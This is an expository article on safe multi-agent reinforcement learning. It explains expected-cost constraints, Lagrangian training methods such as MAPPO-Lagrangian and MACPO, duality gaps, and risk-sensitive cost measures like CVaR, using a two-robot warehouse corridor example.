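# Expected-cost baselines and risk-sensitive objectives in safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

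## Background: reward, cost and chance when several agents learn together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number for how well it did, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so the reward each one earns depends on what the others do. Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. The agents have to earn as much reward as they can while keeping the cost within limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists drone swarms, teams of robots and self-driving cars in traffic as typical applications.

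Most methods limit the expected cost, which is the average harm across runs. A smaller body of work considers how harm varies between runs and gives extra weight to the bad runs or, less often, to the good ones. Comparing these approaches requires a model of how the agents act and some idea of what causes the bad runs.

### Two robots and a corridor

Suppose two robots, A and B, carry goods from a warehouse's storage racks to its packing tables through a single corridor. One robot can drive through at full speed, and two can squeeze past each other if both slow down. The *state* is everything that matters about the warehouse at a given second: where the robots are, how fast they are going, what they carry and which orders are waiting. Each second, each robot chooses an action: drive on, slow down, wait or back up. The pair of choices is the *joint action*. The state and joint action determine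 only the probabilities of the possible next states, because a wheel may slip or a new order may come in.

This model is a *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it, and Littman later made it the framework for multi-agent learning (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). "Markov" means that the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and joint action, not on how the warehouse reached that state.

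Every delivery gives both robots 1 point of *reward*. The *cost* is 1 for each second in which the robots touch each other or a rack, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a shift of 1,000 seconds, and the episode cost is the total cost over the shift. A robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The rule usually gives a probability for each action instead of naming one. The two robots' policies together form the joint policy.

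Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, and Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, both use this set-up under the name of a constrained cooperative Markov game: one reward r(s, a) and one non-negative cost c(s, a) for the whole team, plus a limit d. Leaving out the discount that makes later steps count for less, the team's problem is

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

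where E means the average over episodes and the sums run over the steps of one episode.

Each robot could have its own reward and cost instead of sharing the team's. The general definition that Ghaemi and colleagues give allows a separate reward for every player, so it covers rivals as well as partners. Sharing a cost can also make learning harder. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three warehouse robots carry a large payload that is about to hit an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going. The team's cost measures how bad the crash was, but not which robot's action mattered. If all three are treated as equally responsible during training, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck.

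### Why cost stays apart from reward

Reward and cost can be combined into one number by multiplying the cost by a penalty weight and subtracting it from the reward, but someone then has to decide how many deliveries a second of scraping is worth. With a weight of 0.1, ten seconds of contact cancel one delivery. With a weight of 0.001, the robots may well scrape along the racks all shift, because the deliveries outweigh the penalty. With a weight of 50, they may learn to stay parked, which avoids all cost but earns no reward. Nobody can tell which of these will happen from the weight alone. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, says that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own. A constraint level is in the same units as the thing it limits, so a warehouse manager can understand and dispute a limit such as "at most 25 seconds of contact per shift, on average".

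Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of reward and cost does not guarantee that the final policy respects the cost limit, even with tuned weights. According to *Position*, a weighted sum can also miss some of the best available trade-offs between reward and cost that the constrained version can reach.

Researchers came to accept arguments like these gradually. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, which means trying things out without doing damage. Researchers had not yet agreed on the right formalism, according to OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym*, the suite of simulated tasks released with the proposal. In 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues described the constrained approach as the prevalent one.

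Even when cost is kept separate from reward, training still has to trade deliveries against scrapes. Many methods do this by multiplying cost by a weight, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the price of breaking the constraint. The training process searches for this weight after the designer sets the limit on cost.

The limit d is the *budget*, the largest episode cost that the constraint allows, whether the designer measures that cost by its average or by some other statistic. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses single-agent benchmark tasks in which an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. In its locomotion tasks, a step has a cost of 1 if the simulated robot exceeds a speed threshold. A budget of 25 on the average cost therefore allows the robot to exceed the threshold, on average, in 2.5% of the steps of a full-length episode.

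A budget applies to the total, so the 25 units count the same whether they come one at a time or in a single long scrape. This suits harm that adds up, such as wear, delay or minor contact. It suits a robot arm's torque limit poorly, because exceeding the limit even once can wreck the hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues class such cases separately, as constraints that must hold at every step.

### One joint policy, many episode costs

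If both robots stop learning and run 100 shifts with fixed policies, the episode costs will still differ. In some shifts the robots never touch, and in others they jam in the corridor for minutes. A joint policy therefore has a distribution of costs, and the average is one fact about that distribution.

Part of the spread comes from the environment, such as where the robots start, which orders arrive and whether the floor is wet. The environment alone can make costs vary widely. When Tetteh and Fleming tested their navigation policies, they switched off the agent's own randomness and had it take its average action every time. Costs still varied widely because each episode began with a new layout of hazards.

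The agents' own random choices add to the uncertainty too. In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, as in most of the field, the joint policy is a product of individual policies, so each robot draws its action independently, given what it observes. Suppose A and B arrive at opposite ends of the corridor and each enters with probability one half. They meet in the middle a quarter of the time, and another quarter of the time both wait while the corridor is empty, even though each has followed its own policy correctly. Designers can't always prevent this by making the policies deterministic, because with several constraints the best policy may have to be random. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that choosing randomly among actions can satisfy all the limits in cases where any fixed choice would break one of them.

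To A, B's random choices are much like chance events in the environment, because A controls neither. Son, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for treating the two separately. A teammate can adapt to what A does, unlike a wet floor, so A might sensibly be optimistic about the teammate and neutral about the floor. Both kinds of uncertainty grow when an agent's view is limited, as when a robot behind a rack can't see what is coming. *RiskQ*, a method for training risk-sensitive teams, treats this partial observability as a source of risk, along with an uncertain environment and the varying policies of other agents.

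Partners that are still learning add a different kind of uncertainty. B's learning replaces the joint policy with another one, rather than widening the spread of costs under a single joint policy. The costs that A recorded last week came from sharing the corridor with an earlier version of B, so A's estimate of its own risk becomes outdated while A is computing it. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) describes agents that change their policies in this way as amplifying the uncertainty of the environment. This source of uncertainty disappears once training stops and every policy stays fixed, but the others remain.

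*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls centralised training with decentralised execution the most common type of multi-agent method. The learning process may use information from all the agents, but after training each agent acts only on the information available to it at that moment.

### Mean, quantile and tail

There are several ways to summarise a list of episode costs as one number. Tetteh and Fleming give an example that is easy to adapt to the corridor. Out of 100 episodes, 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The *mean* is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

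A *quantile* is the cost that a stated share of episodes does not exceed. In this example, the 90% quantile is 0, because 90 of the 100 episodes cost nothing, but the 95% quantile is 100. The result can therefore depend heavily on which quantile one picks. A quantile also does not reflect how large the costs above it are. If the ten bad episodes cost 1,000 each, the 90% quantile would still be 0.

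The *tail* is the bad end of the list, and the average over the worst fraction of episodes is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Here the mean of the worst tenth is 100, and it would rise to 1,000 if the bad episodes got ten times worse. CVaR shows bad outcomes that the overall mean hides, but it needs more data to estimate, because with 100 episodes the worst tenth contains only ten.

Risk-sensitive measures add nothing to the mean cost when the only harm that counts is one irreversible failure, costing 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean cost is then the probability of failure, a formulation that Kushwaha and colleagues describe for crashes, falls and bankruptcies. Because an episode has only two possible costs, this probability determines the whole distribution, and policies with the same mean must have the same tail. They can have different tails when the harm in an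 episode can vary in size.

### Three attitudes to risk

The joint policy in the example has 90 shifts that cost nothing and 10 with very high costs, for a mean cost of 10 per shift. A cautious joint policy under which every shift costs exactly 10 has the same mean. A *risk-neutral* designer considers only the mean and so rates the two policies equally. A *risk-averse* designer prefers the cautious policy, and would even accept a steady cost of 12 to avoid the high-cost shifts. A *risk-seeking* designer prefers the first policy, and would turn down a steady cost of 8 to keep the 90 shifts that cost nothing.

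Ghaemi and colleagues note in their review that research on Markov games has traditionally assumed risk neutrality. Risk-seeking makes more sense when the uncertainty comes from a partner who may learn to cooperate than when it comes from a physical hazard such as a wet floor, where it is probably a mistake. Son and colleagues have this optimism about teammates in mind.

Terms like "risk-neutral" and "risk-averse" describe how someone ranks gambles, but they are a poor guide to how strict that person is. A risk-neutral team with a budget of 1 will have to drive far more carefully than a risk-averse team with a budget of 500.

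### Reward or cost, objective or constraint

The term "risk-averse" in a paper's title leaves two things unspecified, and readers easily confuse them. The first is whether the spread that matters is in reward or in cost. The second is whether the risk measure is in the objective, which the agents optimize, or in a constraint, which they only have to satisfy.

Robots that are risk-averse about reward can behave in the opposite way to robots that are risk-averse about cost. Suppose the corridor jams in one shift out of ten, causing deliveries to collapse, while a detour between the racks never jams but scrapes their paintwork on every trip. Robots that are risk-averse about reward take the detour, so their deliveries are steady but their cost is high every shift. Risk aversion about reward protects against shifts with few deliveries, but it protects the racks only if damaging them also lowers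 the reward.

*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gets risk-averse behaviour by sampling from the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution of returns (the reward summed over time) and risk-seeking behaviour by sampling from the highest quarter. The same settings would have the opposite effect if applied to a cost, because high reward is good and high cost is bad.

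A risk measure can apply to reward or cost, in either the objective or a constraint. *RMIX* (2021), a method for teams in the video game StarCraft II, has agents maximise the CVaR of their return. Kushwaha and colleagues list both a cap on the variance of return and a cap on the CVaR of cost as constraints. One of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested subtracts the predicted CVaR of cost from the objective, with a weight fixed for each task.

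| Risk measured on | In the objective | In a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Maximise the CVaR of return (*RMIX*) | Keep the variance of return below a threshold (Kushwaha and colleagues) |
| Cost | Maximise reward minus a fixed weight times the CVaR of cost (Tetteh and Fleming) | Maximise reward while the CVaR of cost stays within the limit (Kushwaha and colleagues) |

Ghaemi and colleagues call risk "explicit" when it appears in the objective and "implicit" when it appears in a constraint, and they classify CVaR as implicit. *RMIX* shows that CVaR also works in the objective, so the labels better describe how CVaR is used than CVaR itself.

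Whether tail cost appears in a constraint or in the objective matters because agents gain nothing by reducing it further once they meet a constraint. If the budget for the worst tenth of shifts is 25 and the robots have reached 25, getting down to 5 brings them no benefit, and they can put all further effort into deliveries. With a fixed weight in the objective, every unit of tail cost carries the same penalty, so the robots may end up well below 25 or well above it, depending on how much reward the deliveries bring. In practice, the two columns are closer than the table suggests. Ghaemi and colleagues observe that researchers usually turn a constraint into part of the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a learned penalty weight. Unlike a fixed weight, it falls when the cost is below the budget.

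## How the expected-cost baseline is set up and trained

The expected-cost baseline consists of methods that penalise or limit the mean cost, and researchers formulate it in three ways. Let π be the joint policy, and let R(π) and C(π) be the mean total reward and mean total cost per episode when the agents follow π.

With a fixed penalty weight w, the team's problem is to

maximise R(π) − w·C(π).

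With a budget d, it is the constrained problem from earlier:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The Lagrangian form joins these two by replacing w with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which can take any value from zero upwards:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d) ].

This is equivalent to the constrained problem. If a policy is over budget, C(π) − d is positive, so increasing λ lowers the bracket without limit, and the policy can't attain the maximum. If a policy is within budget, the bracket is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals R(π). The maximum is therefore the highest reward available within the budget.

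Training algorithms reverse the order of max and min. They hold λ fixed while the agents improve their policies, then adjust λ, and repeat. While λ is fixed, the term λ·d is constant, so the agents are solving the fixed-penalty problem with weight λ. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this idea early on to cooperative teams, solving an unconstrained problem with a modified cost for each setting of the multipliers. Reversing the order can change the answer when several agents act independently.

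### Why a weight depends on scale and a budget does not

Suppose the two warehouse robots can learn only three joint policies, and the designer scores each one with three different weights.

| Joint policy | Mean deliveries | Mean seconds of contact | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Moderate | 100 | 20 | 94 | 80 | 40 |
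| Fast | 130 | 80 | 106 | 50 | −110 |

The moderate policy scores highest for any weight between 0.5 and 2. If the designer awards 10 points per delivery instead of 1, that range becomes 5 to 20, and a weight of 1 selects the fast policy, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. If deliveries still earn 1 point but a new sensor logs contact in tenths of a second, each second of contact adds 10 to the cost. The range then becomes 0.05 to 0.2, and a weight of 1 selects the careful policy.

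A budget of 25 seconds selects the moderate policy in all of these cases. If the sensor counts tenths of a second, the designer has to write the budget as 250, but this unit conversion doesn't require knowing what a delivery is worth.

The right weight can also change when the units stay the same. If a wider corridor halves the fast policy's contact to 40 seconds a shift, a weight of 1 gives that policy a score of 90, ahead of the moderate policy's 80, even though 40 seconds still exceeds the budget. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) describes learning the weight instead of setting it by hand, with slower updates than the policy's.

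### One training round of MAPPO-Lagrangian

Two practical baselines from 2021 apply this mathematics to teams of neural networks. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a learned multiplier to MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), which optimises only reward. MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) builds the constraint into every policy update. Researchers have since replaced parts of both, but later methods still use their structure.

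In both methods the agents share the reward, while each agent has its own cost and its own limit. An agent's cost depends on the state and on that agent's action. This sounds too narrow for collisions, but partners still affect the cost through the state. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, give the example of a car that runs a red light: the other cars may be in no immediate danger, but the disrupted traffic can create hazards for them later. (How a team should divide a single shared budget is a separate problem.)

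Each round of MAPPO-Lagrangian begins with rollouts, in which the robots work a batch of shifts using their current policies. The algorithm stores their observations and actions, along with the reward and cost at each step.

Next come the critics, which are networks that predict future totals. A reward critic predicts the team's future reward from the state, and each agent has a cost critic that predicts its own future cost. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives two *advantages* for each action: how much more reward, and how much more cost, followed from the action than the policy averages in that state. The algorithm then combines them:

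penalised advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage.

Suppose robot A entered the corridor early, which gained 2 points of reward but added 3 seconds of contact. With λ = 0.5, the penalised advantage is 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so training makes early entry more likely. With λ = 0.8, it is 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so training makes early entry less likely.

The agents then update one at a time, in a new random order each round. If A goes first and B second, the algorithm reweights B's data to reflect A's update. For example, if A has become 20% more likely to wait at the corridor, the moments when A waited count 1.2 times as much in B's update. B therefore adapts to A's new policy without new rollouts. If both robots updated at once, each would adapt to the other's old policy.

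A clipping rule keeps each update small by removing the incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If A used to choose an action 30% of the time, raising that probability above 36% brings no further gain from this batch.

The last ingredient is the multiplier step. In its simplest form it is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured mean cost − d)),

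where η is a small step size. With d = 25, η = 0.02 and a starting λ of 0.5, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Measured mean cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 30 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 10 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

The measured costs are invented, but the updates to λ follow the real rule. λ is still 0.80 after round 3, although the robots are already under budget, because it accumulates past violations. By round 4 the robots are far more cautious than the budget requires. λ then falls back to 0.5, its value when they were scraping for 40 seconds a shift.

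Unlike this simple rule, the original pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian resets every agent's multiplier to zero at the start of each update, then alternates a few policy steps with a few multiplier steps on the same batch. The multiplier step also corrects for how far the policy has moved since the rollouts. The designers used five steps in the original experiments and acknowledged that five can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. Zhao and colleagues' method instead keeps its multiplier from one round to the next, as in the table.

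### MACPO's trust-region step

With MAPPO-Lagrangian, an agent that is over budget faces a higher price on cost, and nothing forces its next update to reduce the cost by any particular amount. MACPO puts the limit inside the update. Let x be the change in one agent's network parameters. MACPO looks for the x that will

maximise g·x subject to (C − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the directions in which the reward and that agent's cost rise fastest, and C is the agent's current mean cost. The matrix H measures how quickly the action probabilities shift as the parameters change, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. Researchers call this neighbourhood the *trust region* because the estimates g and b are reliable only near the policy that produced the data.

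If the cost budget is 25 and the agent's mean cost is 23, the update may raise the estimated cost by at most 2. If the mean cost is 28, the update must cut it by at least 3. When no step inside the trust region can do that, the update ignores reward and only lowers cost. After each ordinary step, the algorithm also checks the new policy on its samples and shortens the step if the policy fails.

The theory behind MACPO promises a lot. From one round to the next, reward never falls, and every agent stays within its cost limit. The proof rests on an upper bound:

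new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν × (how far the agents' policies have moved).

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, taken in the state where it is largest and summed over the agents. The constant is ν = 4γ·A/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest cost advantage and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each step counts relative to the one before it.

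This bound allows such small policy updates that training would be very slow. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent is 5 units under budget and the estimated change is zero, the whole team's policy can change by a KL divergence of at most about 0.00013. For one robot choosing between two equally likely actions, that is a shift from 50% to roughly 50.8%.

The guarantee also assumes a starting policy that meets every limit, exact advantages for every state and action, and an exact solution to each agent's update problem. In practice, only the safe starting policy may be available. The practical version of MACPO therefore replaces the worst-case distance with an average over sampled states, uses a hand-picked δ, estimates the advantages with critics, and approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy. These changes make MACPO trainable but together void the guarantee,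 leaving a sensible update rule with a repair step for when it fails.

In the original experiments, different agents controlled different body parts of a simulated robot. The robot moved through corridors, and a step had a cost of 1 if the robot came within 1.8 metres of a wall or fell over. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both soon reduced cost to about zero, even from unsafe starting policies. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. An unconstrained method earned at least as much reward as either of them in every task, but it exceeded the cost limits.

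Zhao and colleagues take a dimmer view of MACPO's practical version. They report that its updates often end up outside the constraint, and that the repair steps undo progress and waste samples. They were proposing a competitor, so they had a reason to look for faults, but the criticism does follow from the approximations. Their own method, MAFOCOPS, first computes an ideal new policy with a formula:

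new probability ∝ old probability × exp(penalised advantage / τ).

In the corridor example with τ = 1, the probability of entering early is multiplied by 1.65 when λ is 0.5 and by 0.67 when λ is 0.8, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, which avoids the large matrix calculation in MACPO. Zhao and colleagues report better results than MACPO on two sets of simulated tasks. However, they choose τ by trial and error, and it is in units of reward, so the method again has a scale-dependent parameter. τ affects how fast the agents learn rather than how much cost they may incur.

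A critic that takes in the whole team's state also becomes unwieldy as the team grows. In *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) developed Scal-MAPPO-L, a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian in which each agent relies on agents within a set number of links in a network. They prove that the team can still improve and meet its constraints when the agents update in sequence, and their benchmark results agree with the theory. The 2026 methods of Patel and Truong and of Zheng and colleagues still start from the same limit on mean cost.

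### When the Lagrangian recovers the constrained optimum

P* is the best reward within the budget, which is the original max-min value. D* is the value with the order reversed, where the algorithm first finds the best policy for each λ and then chooses the λ with the lowest result. D* is never below P*. The difference between them is the *duality gap*, and *strong duality* means that this gap is zero.

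Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the duality gap is zero for a single agent. This holds because a single agent can blend policies. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some third policy. That policy's mean reward and mean cost are mixtures of theirs in the same proportion. In a finite problem, the constrained task then becomes a linear programme, which has no duality gap.

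A zero gap means that the Lagrangian gives the right value, but a policy that is best at the final λ can still exceed the budget. In the warehouse table, with a budget of 25 and λ = 0.5, the moderate and fast policies have the same score, but only the moderate one is within budget.

There is a simple test for whether a particular policy is the constrained optimum. Suppose π is the best policy of all for some λ, meets the budget, and either spends it exactly or has λ = 0. Then for any other policy π′ within the budget,

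R(π′) ≤ R(π′) − λ·(C(π′) − d) ≤ R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d) = R(π).

The first step holds because π′ is within budget, the second because π is best at that λ, and the third because λ·(C(π) − d) is zero. So no permitted policy has a higher expected reward than π. The argument works for any number of agents that share a reward, whether or not there is a duality gap. But it requires π to be the best of all policies at that λ, and neural network training usually finds a policy that small changes can't improve, which is a much weaker property.

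### Two agents without a shared coin

The blending argument fails when agents choose independently. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2 once and share the outcome.

| Joint action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| One chooses 1, the other 2 | 2 | 0 |
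| Both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |

The budget is a mean cost of 0.5. With a shared coin, the agents would both choose 1 on heads and both choose 2 on tails, for a mean reward of 3.5 and a mean cost of 0.5. Without the coin, the best they can do is for each to choose 2 with probability 0.707. They then both choose 2 half the time, which uses up the budget, but they mismatch 41% of the time, and the mean reward falls to about 3.09.

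The Lagrangian doesn't reflect this difference. At λ = 1, its value is D* = 3.5 whether both agents choose 1 or both choose 2, but P* is 3.09. An algorithm that solves the problem at λ = 1 may return the first joint action, which is safe but earns only 3, or the second, which has twice the permitted cost. Neither is the constrained optimum. No other λ helps, because the best joint action is still one of these two: both choose 2 when λ < 1, and both choose 1 when λ > 1.

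A central computer that picked both actions would close the gap, because the team would then be one agent with a larger set of actions. But many methods train centrally and then have each agent act on its own, so they can lose the shared coin once the robots are deployed. Alatur and colleagues note that earlier Lagrangian experiments with cooperative teams had given good results, though without guarantees. Their counterexample doesn't show how often a gap of this size occurs in practice.

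Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, claim that strong duality holds if each agent can always bring the team's cost strictly below the limit, whatever the other agents do. The small game above meets this condition, because either agent can make the cost zero by choosing 1, but it still has a duality gap. The theorem as stated therefore conflicts with a counterexample that is easy to check by hand, and it would be unwise to rely on it for independent policies. The condition is also hard to meet. For example, a robot in a narrow corridor can't keep contact below the limit if its partner is free to ram it.

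### When the agents have different rewards

So far the agents have shared one reward. If each has its own, there may be no policy that is best for everyone, so researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. With a shared constraint, an agent may only consider deviations that keep the team within the limit, so its options depend on what the others do. Game theorists call an equilibrium under this restriction a generalised or constrained Nash equilibrium. They first defined it for one-shot games, according to *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025), and later extended it to Markov games.

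Alatur and colleagues study *potential games*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's own expected reward whenever any one agent changes its policy. A team with a shared reward is the simplest case, and some models of traffic congestion also qualify. Any policy that maximises this function within the constraint is a constrained Nash equilibrium. But the two-agent example is a potential game, so the Lagrangian can fail in potential games too.

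Their alternative avoids multipliers across the team. It starts from a joint policy that meets the constraint. In each round, every agent works out its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs fixed, and only the agent with the most to gain changes. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. It provably reaches an approximate equilibrium, although not always a good one. If the agents in the small game start by both choosing 1, they stay there with a reward of 3, because a lone switch to 2 lowers the reward to 2. When the agents can sample any situation at will, the amount of data proven to be enough grows with the eighth power of the episode length, which is a factor of 10²⁴ for a shift of 1,000 steps. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, drop the turn-taking, so that each agent learns from its own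 actions and rewards and a shared state. They use proximal-point-like updates, which penalise large moves away from the current policy.

Outside potential games, there may be no common function to build a Lagrangian from. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the penalty from each agent's reward, which gives an unconstrained game for each λ. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of that game, play it for a fixed time, measure how far the cost was over or under the limit, adjust λ, and solve the next game. The equilibrium for any one λ may break the constraint, but Das and colleagues prove that the whole sequence, played in order, is a constrained Nash equilibrium whose costs satisfy the constraints with probability one. They call the solution *nonstationary* because the agents' behaviour in a given state changes over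 time.

The multiplier rule shows why a changing policy can keep to a budget. Each step raises λ by at least η × (cost − d), since the floor at zero can only push λ up. Adding up K rounds and rearranging gives

average cost ≤ d + (final λ − initial λ) / (η·K).

As long as λ stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero over the rounds, and the average cost ends up at or below d. In the numerical example, λ starts and ends at 0.5, and the four mean costs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 average 25. In the game without a coin, a multiplier that oscillates around 1 can make both agents play action 2 for a while and then action 1, so alternating over time replaces the coin.

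This suits costs that average out over time, such as energy use or the resting time in Das and colleagues' example of two hunters, but it is a poor fit for a warehouse that would exceed its limit every other week. The method also needs a solver for the unconstrained games, and finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is believed to be computationally intractable in general. Das and colleagues set aside the computation this requires, and they tested the method on a game in which all agents had the same interests. A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own multipliers for its own constraints.

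When two players compete directly, either may have caused a violation, so it is unclear which one to penalise. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, penalise both in a two-player game where one wins what the other loses. Their total excess cost over T episodes grows no faster than √T, so halving the bound on the average excess per episode takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes that each player's actions affect only its own state, so it doesn't cover robots that can block each other. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, extend the Lagrangian approach to games where the agents' model of the world may be wrong. They solve a relaxed version of the problem and recover an exact equilibrium only when the relaxation is tight.

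### How the baseline misses its own target

A limit on the mean doesn't control the tail, but the baseline can also miss the mean itself.

**Oscillation.** In the four-round example, the average cost was on budget, but two of the four policies were over it. If a designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, it might be the one with 40 seconds of contact. A smaller η makes the swings gentler but leaves the team over budget for longer at the start. Having several agents can make the swings worse. If A and B each have a multiplier, the same jam can raise both, and both robots become cautious at the same time. The corridor then empties, both multipliers fall, and the robots jam again.

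The averaging proofs don't help much here, because they apply to the sequence of policies, or to one drawn at random from it. Feng and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, outputs a policy sampled from the training rounds and can favour recent ones. Single-agent research on making the final policy converge includes *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023). Even convergence of the final policy doesn't determine how much harm the agents do during training, which matters if they train on real hardware.

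Engineers often cap the multiplier λ, as Zhao and colleagues do, to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. But the averaging argument relied on λ being free to rise. If the cap is 2 and the robots only slow down once λ reaches 3, λ stays at 2 and the robots stay over budget permanently. Without a cap, if no policy can meet the budget, λ keeps growing and the agents end up optimizing almost entirely for low cost. A steadily rising λ could therefore mean either that the agents are slow to learn or that the budget is impossible to meet.

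**Critic error.** The original MAPPO-Lagrangian estimates the violation from its cost critics. If a critic predicts 5 seconds too few, λ settles when the predicted cost reaches the 25-second limit, although the true mean is 30. More training fixes this only if the critic improves, and the costs it must predict shift every round as its partners' policies change. Errors in the cost advantages penalise the wrong actions even when λ is right.

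Zhao and colleagues estimate the mean from recorded episodes instead, which removes the critic's bias from the multiplier step but leaves sampling noise. If one shift in ten has a cost of 300 and the rest have none, the true mean is 30, which is over budget. A batch of 20 shifts has a 12% chance of including no bad shift. With η = 0.02, λ then falls by 0.5 when it should have risen by 0.1. Larger batches make this error less likely but require more shifts.

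MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS all define their limits on discounted cost, while a warehouse manager counts every second equally. With γ = 0.99, steady contact for one second in four gives a discounted cost of 25, but an undiscounted total of 250 over a 1,000-second shift. If a designer uses the manager's limit of 25 directly as the discounted limit, the robots can therefore have ten times the intended contact even when the algorithm satisfies its constraint. For steady contact, the correct limit is about 2.5. If contact happens mostly at the end of a shift, when the robots are rushing to finish, it adds almost nothing to the discounted sum, and no single conversion factor works.

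## How risk-sensitive objectives are defined and trained

Risk-sensitive training keeps most of the baseline's components, including the critics, the penalty and usually the multiplier, but replaces the mean cost with a statistic that depends on how the costs are spread. This changes only one term in the objective, but it makes training harder, mostly because the new statistic can depend on rare episodes.

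### Four measures of a spread of costs

Let C be the cost of one episode under a fixed joint policy. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which 90 of 100 shifts have a cost of 0 and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation σ is 30.

| Measure | Formula | Setting that gives the mean | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Mean of the worst α fraction of C | α = 1 | 100 at α = 0.1 |
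| Entropic risk | (1/β) ln E[exp(βC)] | β close to 0 | 15.9 at β = 0.01 |
| Mean plus deviation | E[C] + k·σ | k = 0 | 40 at k = 1 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | ∫ w(P(u(C) > z)) dz, for z from 0 upwards | w(p) = p and u(c) = c | 17 if u(c) = c and w(0.1) = 0.17 |

CVaR gives equal weight to every episode in the worst α fraction and no weight to the rest. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible cost. Written out in full, with q(u) for the cost at quantile u, it is

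CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1.

Many papers instead define CVaR as the mean of all costs at or above the (1 − α) quantile. The two definitions agree for continuous costs but not when many episodes have the same cost. At α = 0.2, the worst twenty shifts in the example are ten that cost 100 and ten that cost nothing, so the integral definition gives a CVaR of 50. The quantile definition gives the ordinary mean of 10, because the 80% quantile is 0 and every shift costs at least 0. Such ties are common when cost is the number of seconds of contact. Tetteh and Fleming use the integral, which handles them correctly.

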